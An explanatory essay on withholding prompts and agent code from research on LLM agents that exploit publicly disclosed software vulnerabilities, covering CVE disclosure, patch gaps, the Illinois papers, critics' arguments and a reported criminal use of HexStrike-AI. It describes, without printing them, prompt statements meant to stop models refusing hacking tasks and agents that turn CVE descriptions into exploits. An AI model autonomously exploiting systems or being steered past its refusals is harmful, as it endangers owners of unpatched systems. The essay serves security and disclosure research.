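# Withholding prompts and agent code from AI hacking research when the vulnerabilities are already public

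## From a public vulnerability record to a working attack

Since 2024, researchers have published studies in which an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and a command line, breaks into software without human help. Several of these studies use flaws already listed in a public database. In some of them, the researchers report success rates and costs but withhold the instructions they gave the model (the prompt) and the program that ran it (the agent code), because both might help criminals. Critics reply that the flaws are already public, and that nobody can check a result without being able to repeat it. The dispute depends on what information the public receives when a flaw is disclosed, and how much work it takes to turn that information into an attack.

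### One flaw, from discovery to the last patch

Tidebook is an imaginary open-source web program that small harbours use to rent out berths. One of its settings pages does not check who is requesting it, so a customer with an ordinary account can use it to gain the harbour master's rights. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability, meaning that the software's maintainers do not yet know about it.

On 3 March a researcher finds the flaw, and two days later she reports it privately to the maintainers. They agree on an embargo, a period during which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private. This is called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports to the maintainer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that mediates in such cases, describes the finder and vendor negotiating the date, sometimes through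 a third party. Under full disclosure, she would have published everything at once, whether or not a fix existed, and possibly without telling the maintainers. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls coordinated disclosure today's de facto practice.

The maintainers request a CVE number on 10 March and receive CVE-1900-0417, which for now is only a reservation. (The CVE list sets aside the prefix 1900 for examples.) On 21 April they put the corrected code into Tidebook's public repository. On 12 May they release version 4.2 with the correction and publish a security advisory on their website. The CVE record appears a day later. On 20 May a stranger posts a short script that opens the forbidden page from a customer's account. By 9 June somebody has published a program that takes over the whole installation. The last harbour installs version 4.2 on 30 November.

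Five different things became public in those weeks, on five different days.

| Item | Public on | What it gives a reader | What an attacker must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 21 April | The changed lines of code | That the change closes a security hole, and how to reach the hole in older versions |
| Vendor's advisory | 12 May | A warning, the affected versions, advice to update | Where the flaw sits and how to trigger it |
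| CVE description | 13 May | A number, the product, the kind of flaw | Much the same |
| Proof of concept | 20 May | Code that shows the flaw can be triggered | How to gain something by triggering it |
| Exploit | 9 June | Code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw to gain something, here control of the installation | Which harbours still run the old version, and how to get in unnoticed |

A flaw is an N-day vulnerability from the day it becomes public until the last system is patched. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the systems that need it. It was 21 days for a harbour that updated on the day of the release and 223 days for the slowest one. During the weeks under embargo, the flaw was neither a zero-day nor an N-day, since the maintainers knew of it and the public did not. The start of the N-day period is also less definite than it appears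 in the table. Most people could first learn of the flaw on 12 May, but anyone who read the repository closely could have worked it out three weeks earlier.

### What a CVE record contains

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known software flaw a number and a short description. The MITRE Corporation has maintained it since 1999 with sponsorship from the US government, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards institute, NIST. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), counted more than 460 organisations with the authority to write records, including software companies, open-source projects and research groups. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to write a record to the organisation whose area of responsibility fits the flaw best.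 This is often the supplier of the faulty product, which has the most to lose from a detailed description.

The rules require little detail. A record must identify at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, summarise it in prose and link to at least one public reference. Naming the version that contains the fix is recommended but not required. An author who cannot yet determine the type of flaw may leave it open for now. For Tidebook, one sentence would be enough: "A missing authorisation check in versions before 4.2 lets a logged-in user gain administrator rights." A reader would then know which program to look at and what sort of mistake to look for, but not which page is at fault or what to send to it.

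A CVE record doesn't have to explain how to trigger the flaw, and the format's field for exploits is optional. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), the University of Illinois paper at the centre of the withholding dispute, notes that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to reconstruct the steps. The researchers could not reproduce some of the flaws they considered for their tests, in part because the CVE descriptions gave too little detail.

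More is public than the one-sentence summary in a CVE record. The CVE Program does not allow a record to be the only place a flaw is first disclosed, so some other public page must exist by the time the record appears. That page may be a three-line notice or a long technical analysis with working code. The amount of public information, and the work left for an attacker, can therefore vary widely between flaws with equally short CVE descriptions.

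The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, usually copies a new record within an hour. For some records, its staff then add a severity score, a standard class of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products, all from public material. They now concentrate on flaws that attackers are known to be using, software in federal use and software that meets a government definition of "critical". Tidebook's record would probably get none of these additions. In SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group says that a CVE number shows that a flaw exists, but defenders also need to know whether anyone can exploit it and whether anyone already does.

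Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 17,004 vulnerabilities published in October 2026, up from 4,235 in October 2025. An agent built to start from public descriptions therefore has about four times as many new ones to choose from each month. The increase doesn't show that software acquired four times as many flaws, because the count is based on publication dates and reporting habits differ a good deal between organisations.

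### Disclosed does not mean patched

A vulnerability can be made public without being fixed. The CVE Program tells the organisations that write its records to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, including for products that no longer receive fixes, which it has them tag as unsupported. Those products may never get a patch. Even when a patch exists, somebody has to install it, and neither MITRE nor those organisations help with that.

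This is why the same flaw can be fixed on one machine and still exploitable on another. Fang and colleagues define a "one-day" vulnerability, their term for an N-day, as one that has been disclosed but not patched *in a system*. In their notation, somebody discovers the flaw at time *t* = 0, it becomes public at *t* = 1, and the system receives its patch at some later time *t* = *n*. They consider an attacker who has the vulnerability's description and works between *t* = 1 and *t* = *n*.

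Real patch gaps vary widely. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own models, examined 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The median fix was in Mozilla's public code repository for 19 days before a Firefox release delivered it to users, and Firefox is a favourable case because it downloads updates automatically. Microsoft publishes most Windows patches, together with short advisories, on one fixed day a month. Its Autopatch service then typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of the enrolled machines in a fleet, and does not force a restart until day 11.

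Attackers can learn from a published patch by comparing the old and new versions of a program, finding what changed and working back to the flaw. This used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch for the flaw it used. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days (vulnerabilities that were already public) took a month or more to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced its first working exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour.

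The same study shows why a proof of concept and an exploit need separate names. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, turned 11 of the 18 Firefox patches into a proof of concept, in this case a crash that occurred in the old version but not in the patched one. It turned only 2 into exploits. Mythos Preview produced 14 proofs of concept and 8 exploits. On 21 Windows flaws, for which the models had no source code, Opus 4.8 achieved a crash in 15 cases and full control in none, while Mythos Preview achieved a crash in 18 and full control in 8. The Firefox figures call for some caution because the tests targeted the JavaScript engine on its own, not the complete browser. How much work remains after a proof of concept also depends on the kind of flaw. Memory errors like these require a lot more work, but in a case like Tidebook's, where the proof of concept already opens a page that grants power,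 very little may remain.

### The parts of a hacking agent

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program around it to attack anything. This program is called the agent code, or scaffold, and the model and program together make up the agent. The agent code sends the model the prompt, which is the written instructions at the start of the task, along with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a web page or run a command. The agent code carries out the request, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. The run log is the complete record of requests and results.

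Fang and colleagues list four components of their agent: the base model, the prompt, the agent framework and the tools. Their agent code was 91 lines, built on the public software library LangChain, and their prompt was 1,056 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The tools were web browsing, web search, a terminal, file editing and a code interpreter. Xiao and colleagues gave their agent only a shell and a text editor, with no internet access.

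A paper can publish these parts separately, up to a point. It can easily name the model and its version, and anyone who can buy access can then use the same model. The tools are mostly standard software that the paper can identify in a sentence. The prompt and the agent code are the authors' own work, and they can release either without the other, although the prompt is often embedded in the code and has to be extracted first. Even then, the separation is incomplete because the tool descriptions also steer the model.

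Run logs are the most revealing part because a full log includes the prompt and, if the run succeeded, the working exploit that the agent wrote. Authors who want to keep either private must edit the logs heavily or replace them with summaries, such as the average number of actions per vulnerability that Fang and colleagues report.

A reader also needs to know what the agent received at the start, and the five items in the Tidebook table apply here too. The Illinois agent could retrieve the CVE description. In the Firefox tests, the agent got the patch, the component name and a severity rating, but no advisory text, and the researchers had removed the maintainers' test for the flaw. In the Windows tests, it got the advisory and both the old and new versions of the program. All three are N-day experiments, but some agents started closer to a working exploit than others, so their success rates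 can't be compared without knowing what each agent received.

### One success in five tries

Language models do not behave identically from run to run, so researchers let an agent attempt each vulnerability several times. There are two common ways to report the outcome. The success rate per run is the share of all attempts that worked. Pass at 5 is the share of vulnerabilities on which at least one of five attempts worked. If every attempt on a given flaw succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

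pass at 5 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

and an agent that succeeds in only one run out of five (*p* = 0.2) still has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success.

Pass at 5 and the success rate per run can differ widely in the same experiment. For the Illinois agent with OpenAI's model GPT-4, Fang and colleagues report a pass at 5 of 86.7 per cent, or 13 of 15 vulnerabilities, and a success rate per run of 40 per cent. If every flaw had been equally hard, the formula would give a pass at 5 of 92 per cent for that success rate. The actual figure is lower because the flaws varied in difficulty. The agent never succeeded on two of them, and more attempts on the easy ones could not make up for that.

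Xiao and colleagues measured the unevenness directly. With three tries at each of the 18 Firefox patches, Opus 4.8 produced at least one proof of concept for 11 of them. With 50 tries at each, it succeeded in all 50 on only one patch, while Mythos Preview did so on 7.

Pass at 5 matters more for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software, because failed attempts there cost a few dollars and alert nobody. The success rate per run matters more against a live system, where a failed attempt may crash the machine or give the attacker away. It also matters more for a researcher who wants to repeat the experiment. At 40 per cent per run, a single attempt is more likely to fail than succeed, so one failure is almost no evidence about whether the published result was right.

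## What the Illinois papers held back and why

Between February and June 2024, Daniel Kang, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and several co-authors released three papers about AI agents that hack without human help. In the February paper, the agents attacked websites that the authors had built for the purpose. In the April paper, they attacked real software using a description of each flaw, and in the June paper they did so without the descriptions. The authors kept their prompts private throughout, but their reasons changed, and at first they gave none for the June paper.

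### The April experiment

For the April paper, Fang and colleagues collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Fourteen came from the CVE list, although two share a number, and one came from a 2017 academic study of attacks that exploit simultaneous requests to a database. The set covered website software, Python packages and a tool for running programs in isolated containers. Eight of the 15 had a severity rating of "high" or "critical". The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, so the attacks could not harm anyone.

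The researchers ran the same agent with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and with eight open-source models. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and the other nine models exploited none. Two widely used security scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, but this comparison is weak because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the vulnerabilities and acknowledge that neither program can exploit a vulnerability autonomously. GPT-4 failed on a web application whose menus it could not navigate, and on a vulnerability with a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

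The authors reported only the pass at 5, 87 per cent, in their abstract. In February they had justified this measure by arguing that an attacker needs to succeed only once. The success rate per run was 40 per cent, or 30 successes in 75 runs. All 30 came from the 13 vulnerabilities that GPT-4 exploited at least once, which make up the 87 per cent, and even on those the agent succeeded on average only a little more than twice in five attempts.

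Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them, so GPT-4 probably did not rely on remembered attacks for those nine. It could still have looked them up, because one of its tools returned web search results. Fang and colleagues do not report whether the agent used this tool to find existing exploits, as critics soon pointed out.

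The agent did far worse without the CVE description. It exploited one vulnerability out of 15, or 7 per cent, even though it correctly identified five. Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting one, but their figures support this only in part. The agent exploited just one of the five vulnerabilities it had identified itself, compared with 13 of 15 when it had the description. The description may have told it more than which flaw to look for. The search may also have used up much of GPT-4's context window, a limit that the authors mention.

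Two numbers from this test are inconsistent. The authors report that GPT-4 identified 55.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. They count 11 such vulnerabilities, but no whole number out of 11 comes to 55.6 per cent, though five out of nine does. The run logs would probably show where the mistake is.

Removing the CVE description showed how much the agent depended on public information. The researchers did not run a similar test in April with the prompt removed or simplified, so the paper does not measure what the prompt contributed.

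### What readers received

In the April paper, Fang and colleagues list the vulnerabilities with their CVE numbers, dates and severity ratings. They name the ten models, the tools and the public software library they used, and describe the agent's basic design. They also report the average cost of a run and the average number of actions for each vulnerability, which ranges from 10.6 to 48.6.

The Illinois researchers describe the prompt in a single sentence, as detailed instructions that encourage the agent to be creative, not give up and try different approaches, and they say they are withholding it. They also leave out the agent code, giving its length but no reason for the omission. Instead of run logs, they provide averages and short accounts of a few attacks.

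The other papers divide the material differently. The last column of the table describes the June paper in its revised version of March 2026.

| | Fang and colleagues, February 2024 | Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | Zhu and colleagues, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 vulnerabilities in purpose-built websites | 15 publicly known vulnerabilities | 14 publicly known vulnerabilities, hidden from the agents |
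| Prompt | Withheld, with a short description | Withheld, with its length and a short description | Withheld, with an outline of its components |
| Agent code | Withheld | Not published, no reason given | Withheld |
| Background documents for the agent | Titles withheld | None mentioned | Titles published |
| Offer to share on request | Details, for researchers | The prompt | None mentioned |
| Stated reasons | Security custom and the authors' own judgement | OpenAI's request and best practice | OpenAI's request and best practice |

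### An appeal to custom

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported the February experiment, in which GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities (73.3 per cent) within five attempts each, without being told which flaw each site contained. It succeeded in 42.7 per cent of individual runs. GPT-3.5 exploited one vulnerability, and the eight open-source models exploited none.

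The authors gave the agent a detailed prompt and six documents about web hacking, taken unchanged from the public web. They withheld the prompt and the documents' titles. When they removed the documents and used a simpler prompt, GPT-4's success rate within five attempts fell sharply, to 13 per cent.

The Illinois researchers argue in their impact statement that security researchers commonly describe the overall method of an attack but hold back the code and detailed instructions, to allow time for defences. They also believe a public release would do more harm than good. They told OpenAI about their findings before publication, but they do not mention any request from the company.

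The custom they describe is normally temporary, because the reason for secrecy ends once someone has had a chance to fix the problem. Here it is unclear who was supposed to fix what. The test websites belonged to the authors, so there was no outside maintainer to warn. The obvious candidate was OpenAI, whose public interface, the authors report, did not block the hacking at the time. If the flaw was that GPT-4 would hack on request, OpenAI was in the position of the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, the two sides would then have agreed on a date or a condition for publishing the rest, but the authors set neither.

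After the sandbox tests, the researchers ran the agent on about 50 real websites, and it found a vulnerability in one of them. They tried to contact the site's creator but could not find an address, so they decided to withhold the site's identity until they could report the flaw. This follows the usual practice quite closely, since it protects a particular site from a particular flaw and, unlike their decision to withhold the prompt, would end once the owner knew.

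### A request from OpenAI

By April, the main reason was a request from OpenAI. In their ethics statement, Fang and colleagues write that they disclosed their findings to the company, which "explicitly requested" that they not release their prompts to the public, so they would provide them only on request. They do not say that OpenAI asked them to withhold the agent code, and they may give no reason for leaving it out because the request did not mention it.

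They also argue that withholding the prompts is in line with best practice because many papers on advanced machine learning and on security omit specific details for ethical reasons. Elsewhere in the paper, they support their offer to share the prompt on request by citing "prior work", which is their own paper from February.

The ethics statement names one example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3. The paper won a best paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Fang and colleagues do not specify which details Brown and colleagues withheld or what the ethical reason was. The best-known thing OpenAI withheld at the time was GPT-3 itself, which outsiders could use through the company's service but could not download.

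Withholding a model is quite different from withholding a prompt. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it. The Illinois authors had no such control over GPT-4, which paying customers could already use, and they were withholding perhaps two pages of instructions for it. A paper whose authors left out the prompts because they considered them dangerous would be a closer precedent. The phrase "specific details" is too general to show that Brown and colleagues did this, so the example lends little support to the April decision.

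Withholding had also made research harder for Fang and colleagues themselves. Mary Phuong and colleagues had tested language model agents on hacking tasks at about the same time, and their results looked much weaker. Fang and colleagues write that they find the difference hard to understand because the details of the other agent are not public. They guess that the difference is largely due to the prompt. If they are right, a good prompt would be valuable to an attacker, which is a reason to keep it private, but it would also be the first thing another research group needed to compare the two results.

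### The zero-day paper and its revision

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* followed in June 2024. In the current version, all 14 vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, so they are N-day in the ordinary sense. The title uses "zero-day" to refer to what the agents knew. The authors chose flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended and gave the agents no description of them. They also checked by hand that the agents did not look the vulnerabilities up with a search engine, a precaution the April paper does not mention.

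The researchers used a team of agents because a single agent tended to get stuck on one type of attack and had difficulty going back to try another. A planning agent explores the website and decides what to try and where. A manager then passes the work to one of six other agents, most of which specialise in one type of web attack, and uses the results to plan the next attempt.

The June 2024 version has no ethics statement and mentions neither a decision to withhold anything nor a request from OpenAI. Both appear in the revised version that Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published under the same title at EACL, a conference on language technology, in March 2026. They write that they are not releasing the code or the prompts because OpenAI asked them to keep their agents confidential. The request reported in April 2024 concerned only prompts, and Zhu and colleagues do not say whether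 OpenAI made a second request or whether they are describing the earlier one more broadly. They also do not offer to share the material with researchers who ask.

They too call the decision best practice, citing the same group's February and April papers and a guide to vulnerability disclosure from OWASP, an organisation that publishes web security guidance. The two earlier papers show the group has been consistent, but they aren't independent evidence of what other researchers do.

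The agent team's reported success rate also fell between the June 2024 and 2026 versions, from 53 to 42 per cent within five attempts and from 33.3 to 18 per cent per run. Zhu and colleagues do not mention the earlier figures. The new per-run rate is still 4.3 times that of a single GPT-4 agent without a description of the vulnerability, so the paper's main claim, that a team does better than one agent, does not depend on the higher figures.

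Although the code and full prompts remain private, the 2026 version reveals more than either earlier paper. An appendix outlines what the prompts contain: the general goal, each agent's role, the knowledge it can draw on, the actions it can take, and statements intended to keep the model from refusing the task. Another appendix gives the titles of 15 background documents, mostly books, talks and tutorials about types of web attack. The authors had considered this kind of information too sensitive to publish in February 2024. The list seems incomplete, since the main text refers to five or six documents per agent and the appendix names at most four for any agent.

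The statements against refusals may help explain OpenAI's interest in the prompts. Wording that reliably stops a model from refusing exposes a weakness in OpenAI's own product, which the public CVE records for the target software would not reveal. Zhu and colleagues do not give this as a reason, and they publish the general approach, so only the exact wording remains private.

That wording may also need to change between models. When the researchers repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, they had to revise the opening of the prompt to reduce refusals. With the new opening, o3 refused in 2.9 per cent of cases, but it performed slightly worse than GPT-4, with a success rate of 36 per cent within five attempts. In 30 per cent of its attempts, it copied commands from the background documents without adapting them to the website it was attacking.

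The conference also had Zhu and colleagues fill in a checklist on responsible research, and they left the question about potential risks blank. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because they left nearly every other question blank too, and the paper has a section on ethics.

### OpenAI's side of the story

OpenAI's reasons are known only secondhand. In April 2024, Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* reported that the company had asked the researchers not to disclose their prompts, to keep criminals from repeating the experiment. OpenAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment. *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), a news article from the university, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to the technology site The Register. The spokesperson thanked the researchers and said the company was always working to make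 its systems more robust against malicious use. The statement does not mention the prompts, and Adams does not make clear which of the papers it was about.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Kang told Axios that their work technically violated GPT-4's terms of service and that the company could ban them from using it, though it had been responsive to their reports. GPT-4 was the only model that had exploited any of the vulnerabilities in the April paper, so a ban would have made the research difficult to continue. This dependence makes their compliance with OpenAI's request in April poor evidence of how dangerous they thought the prompt was, though it doesn't show that OpenAI threatened them or that they disagreed with the request. They had already withheld their prompt in February, apparently without being asked.

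Kang's public comments suggest that he was more concerned about where the technology was heading than about the agent he had already built. He told Axios that many readers took the work as a strong claim about what agents could do at the time, when it was meant to show a trend. Adams quotes him from the security publication Dark Reading as saying that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do." On that view, experts have little need of the Illinois prompt, and a ready-made prompt would be more useful to people without their expertise. Kang told Adams that ChatGPT's importance for non-experts had drawn him to the subject.

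His own proposal, according to Adams, was a "two-tiered approach" to restricting the model. The public would get a limited version that could not perform the dangerous tasks, while authorised developers could use a less restricted one. A leaked prompt would then be much less useful to an outsider, if the limits on the public version held.

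## The argument that public CVEs leave little to protect

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, criticised the Illinois group's secrecy twice in early 2024. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), written after the February paper, he called it "somewhat strange" to withhold details of attacks that were not new. He thought publishing the prompts was unlikely to put anyone at risk. He pointed out that older tools such as sqlmap and Burp already exploit the same kinds of website flaws by brute force, and that the researchers had not compared their agent with them.

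His essay on the April paper, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), contains a fuller argument. Rohlf does not number his premises, but they run as follows:

1. The vulnerabilities are already public.
2. Public exploits exist for 11 of them, each linked from its entry in the National Vulnerability Database.
3. Most of these exploits are only a few lines long.
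4. Everyone should assume that attackers already have tools similar to the Illinois agent.
5. Releasing the research would therefore put no systems or people at risk.
6. Secrecy only deprives defenders of information they need.

Rohlf accepts that the researchers were entitled to withhold their work and assumes that they acted in good faith. His complaint that nobody can check their result is a separate objection. The first three premises are about the vulnerabilities, and only the fourth is about hacking tools like the one the researchers kept private.

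### Public flaws on unpatched machines

The flaws were already public, but a public flaw may still be unpatched, and most of these were very recent. Eleven became public between 31 January and 18 March 2024, four of them in the last week of that period, and the paper appeared in April. Some installations had probably not been updated by then.

Nobody seems to have counted the systems still unpatched for those 15 flaws, but figures exist for a more prominent one. In late August 2025, Citrix disclosed a critical flaw in NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, found about 28,000 at first and nearly 8,000 a week later, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws*. That response was fast by industry standards, but it still left thousands of machines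 open to anyone with a working exploit.

Koshy (2024) raised this problem on the security mailing list Dailydave within days of Rohlf's essay. Koshy first recommended the essay, in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, but added two days later that what matters is how quickly flaws are exploited compared with how quickly they are patched, and that the people doing the patching were losing. Koshy thought this was probably an independent issue, and to some extent it is. An unpatched machine is in danger from any working exploit, so if one is already public, a second adds little. Public flaws can still do harm because of the patch gap, but that does not settle whether the Illinois prompt would have increased the harm.

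### The 11 public exploits

Two counts of 11 in this dispute are easy to confuse. Of the same 15 vulnerabilities, Rohlf found public exploits for 11, and Fang and colleagues counted 11 that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Rohlf does not list his 11, so the exact overlap is unclear, but the two groups must share at least seven.

The public exploits weaken the paper's claim about GPT-4's ability, because the agent could have found them with its web search. Maruccia's article *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* lends this suspicion some support. It wrongly calls the flaws zero-days, but it reports that GPT-4 needed the full CVE description and further information from the links in it. Rohlf found the exploits through such links.

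Rohlf also ran a small test. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw, apparently the one in the container program runc, and the model failed to exploit it. The description left out a detail that the public exploits included. This fits his view that the agent relied on other people's exploits, though he tested only one flaw and does not say how many attempts he made. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, was also unconvinced by the result and told The Stack that the paper showed "no real evidence". The Stack does not report his view on whether releasing the prompt would be dangerous.

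But public exploits cannot explain all of the agent's successes. If Rohlf counted 11 out of 15, he found no exploit for four of the flaws. The agent failed on only two flaws, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. (The minimum falls to one if he counted the two flaws that share a CVE number as one.) One of these successes was ACIDRain, the database attack from the 2017 academic study. It has no CVE number, so Rohlf had no National Vulnerability Database entry with links to follow. The agent could still draw on the study, but it had to write and run its own code for the attack. Rohlf also made his count after the experiment and does not say when each exploit appeared, so some may not have been available to the agent.

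The third premise, that most of the exploits are only a few lines long, is Rohlf's own judgement, and nothing in the April paper contradicts it. One of the flaws leaks a secret key to anyone who visits a particular web address, so exploiting it takes almost no code. But a short exploit can take a lot of effort to apply. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, the agent took 100 actions, 70 of them to navigate the website. Rohlf concludes that GPT-4 was useful for joining existing pieces of code and automating tedious work, and that this was not a new hacking ability. He may well be right, but automating tedious work would also help a criminal with many targets.

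Fang and colleagues estimated the cost of that work. A run cost $3.52 on average, so at a success rate of 40 per cent, each successful exploit cost $8.80. They put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour at $50 an hour. The comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage, because an expert who began with a public exploit of a few lines might need only a few minutes. An attacker would save more by running many copies of the agent at once, which is much easier than hiring many experts.

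Rohlf also suspected that the 15 flaws were unusually easy because the researchers had kept only those they could reproduce. Later work from Kang's laboratory suggests Rohlf was right. In *CVE-Bench*, a talk about a benchmark of the same name, Kang describes 40 critical flaws in open-source software, all taken from a fixed range of dates to avoid a biased sample. GPT-4o exploited up to about 15 per cent of them when it was told about the vulnerability in advance, and about 10 per cent when it was not. The April paper used a different model, so the choice of flaws may not explain the whole drop from 87 per cent. Still, anyone who obtained the Illinois agent in 2024 and tried it on other flaws should probably have expected a success rate well below the published one.

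### An exploit for one flaw, an agent for many

An exploit for the missing permission check in Tidebook, the imaginary harbour program, works only on old versions of Tidebook and becomes useless when the last harbour installs version 4.2. The Illinois researchers, by contrast, used a single agent for all 15 vulnerabilities, and it retrieved each CVE description separately. Someone with a copy of the agent could have given it the description of a flaw that became public the following month.

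The main weakness in Rohlf's argument is that it doesn't show that publishing the agent would do little harm. If a flaw and its exploit are already public, publishing another exploit for it does little harm, but the agent can also attack flaws that nobody has written an exploit for yet. Rohlf remarks that thousands of CVEs appear every year and that the paper's 15 are a very small subset. He meant that the sample was too small to support the paper's conclusions, but the other CVEs are also potential targets for the agent.

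| | What is already public | What release adds | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for one CVE | The flaw, usually a patch, and often a proof of concept or another exploit | Little if a working exploit is public; otherwise a finished attack that stays useful until the last system is patched | Attackers who cannot write exploits; owners who want to check whether their own system is vulnerable |
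| Prompt | General advice on hacking and on instructing models, and the authors' short description of their prompt | Wording that the authors have tested on this kind of task, possibly including wording that prevents refusals | Anyone with suitable agent code and access to the model, including criminals, defenders and other researchers |
| General agent with its prompt | The software library, the standard tools and the basic design; by 2025, also complete agents from other developers | A working program that can take the next CVE description, and the time saved by not having to build one | Attackers with many targets and little time or skill; defenders testing their own systems; researchers repeating the experiment |

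Rohlf also wanted to see the model's outputs, which carry a different risk from the prompt. The log of a successful run contains the exploit, so publishing it is much like publishing an exploit for that one CVE. Rohlf's argument for releasing the logs is strong for the 11 flaws with public exploits.

There is some evidence that agents of this type can attack flaws that their developers have not described to them. In the original version of the Illinois group's June 2024 paper, the team of agents exploited 8 of 15 such flaws, while a single agent exploited 3, according to New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate*.

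Attackers might use a publicly released general agent to exploit newly disclosed flaws. The security researcher Muhammad Osama published HexStrike-AI, an open-source framework that lets AI agents run security tools, and intended it for testing defences. In early September 2025, SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against three NetScaler flaws that Citrix had disclosed the week before. One was the flaw that Shadowserver had been tracking.

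The evidence for this case is weak. It comes from Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), an article by a company that sells security products. Its claims about faster attacks and hidden access programs on victims' servers rest on dark-web chatter, and people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* refers more cautiously to "alleged threat actors". The size of the framework is also uncertain, since Check Point counts more than 150 specialised agents and SC Media more than a dozen. Either way, it was much larger than the 91-line Illinois agent. The case makes it plausible that criminals take an interest in a released agent within days, but it is poor evidence of how much the agent helps them.

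Security researchers have since disagreed about which part is more dangerous to publish. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in open-source applications, includes its harness, the program that runs the tests. The researchers withhold the agents' exploits and run logs because these would give an attacker a working exploit against the tested versions. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of Rohlf's about the Illinois paper, but the situations differ because the researchers found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building the benchmark, and only some are public.

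Another security researcher, Heelan, published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* with the full code, the raw data and a detailed account of two agents that wrote exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The flaw was a zero-day with no public exploits, so Heelan could not have justified the release by saying that exploits were already available. The agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour. Heelan believes that people should prepare for exploit writing on an industrial scale even if it never arrives, because preparing unnecessarily would do less harm than being unprepared.

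### Whether attackers already have such tools

Rohlf can still answer the objection about reusable agents with his fourth premise, that attackers already have similar agents. If they do, one more makes little difference, whatever flaws it can attack. The case for releasing the agent therefore depends much more on this premise than on the number of public exploits. Rohlf says everyone should assume the premise is true but gives no direct evidence for it.

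The tools he names do not prove his point, because programs such as sqlmap automate particular kinds of attack but cannot read the description of an unfamiliar flaw and work out how to exploit it. The agent's simplicity is better evidence, since a capable criminal could presumably write 91 lines of code too. How well a home-made version would work depends on how much of the original's success came from its prompt.

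*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper that calls for building offensive agents for defence, makes the same assumption for a different purpose. It assumes that attackers have the best available agents, either through a company's service or on their own computers. This is prudent for a defender, because if the assumption is wrong, she has only prepared for a stronger attacker than she faces. It is less prudent for a researcher deciding whether to publish an agent, because if attackers do not have one, publication would give it to them.

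Different attackers also have different tools. An intelligence service could have built something like the Illinois agent in 2024, and an experienced criminal group probably could too. Maruccia reports that Kang was worried about "script kiddies", people who attack systems with programs they could not write. They were much less likely to have such an agent in April 2024. By September 2025 they could download HexStrike-AI, so Rohlf's premise is now more plausible for general agents than it was when he wrote.

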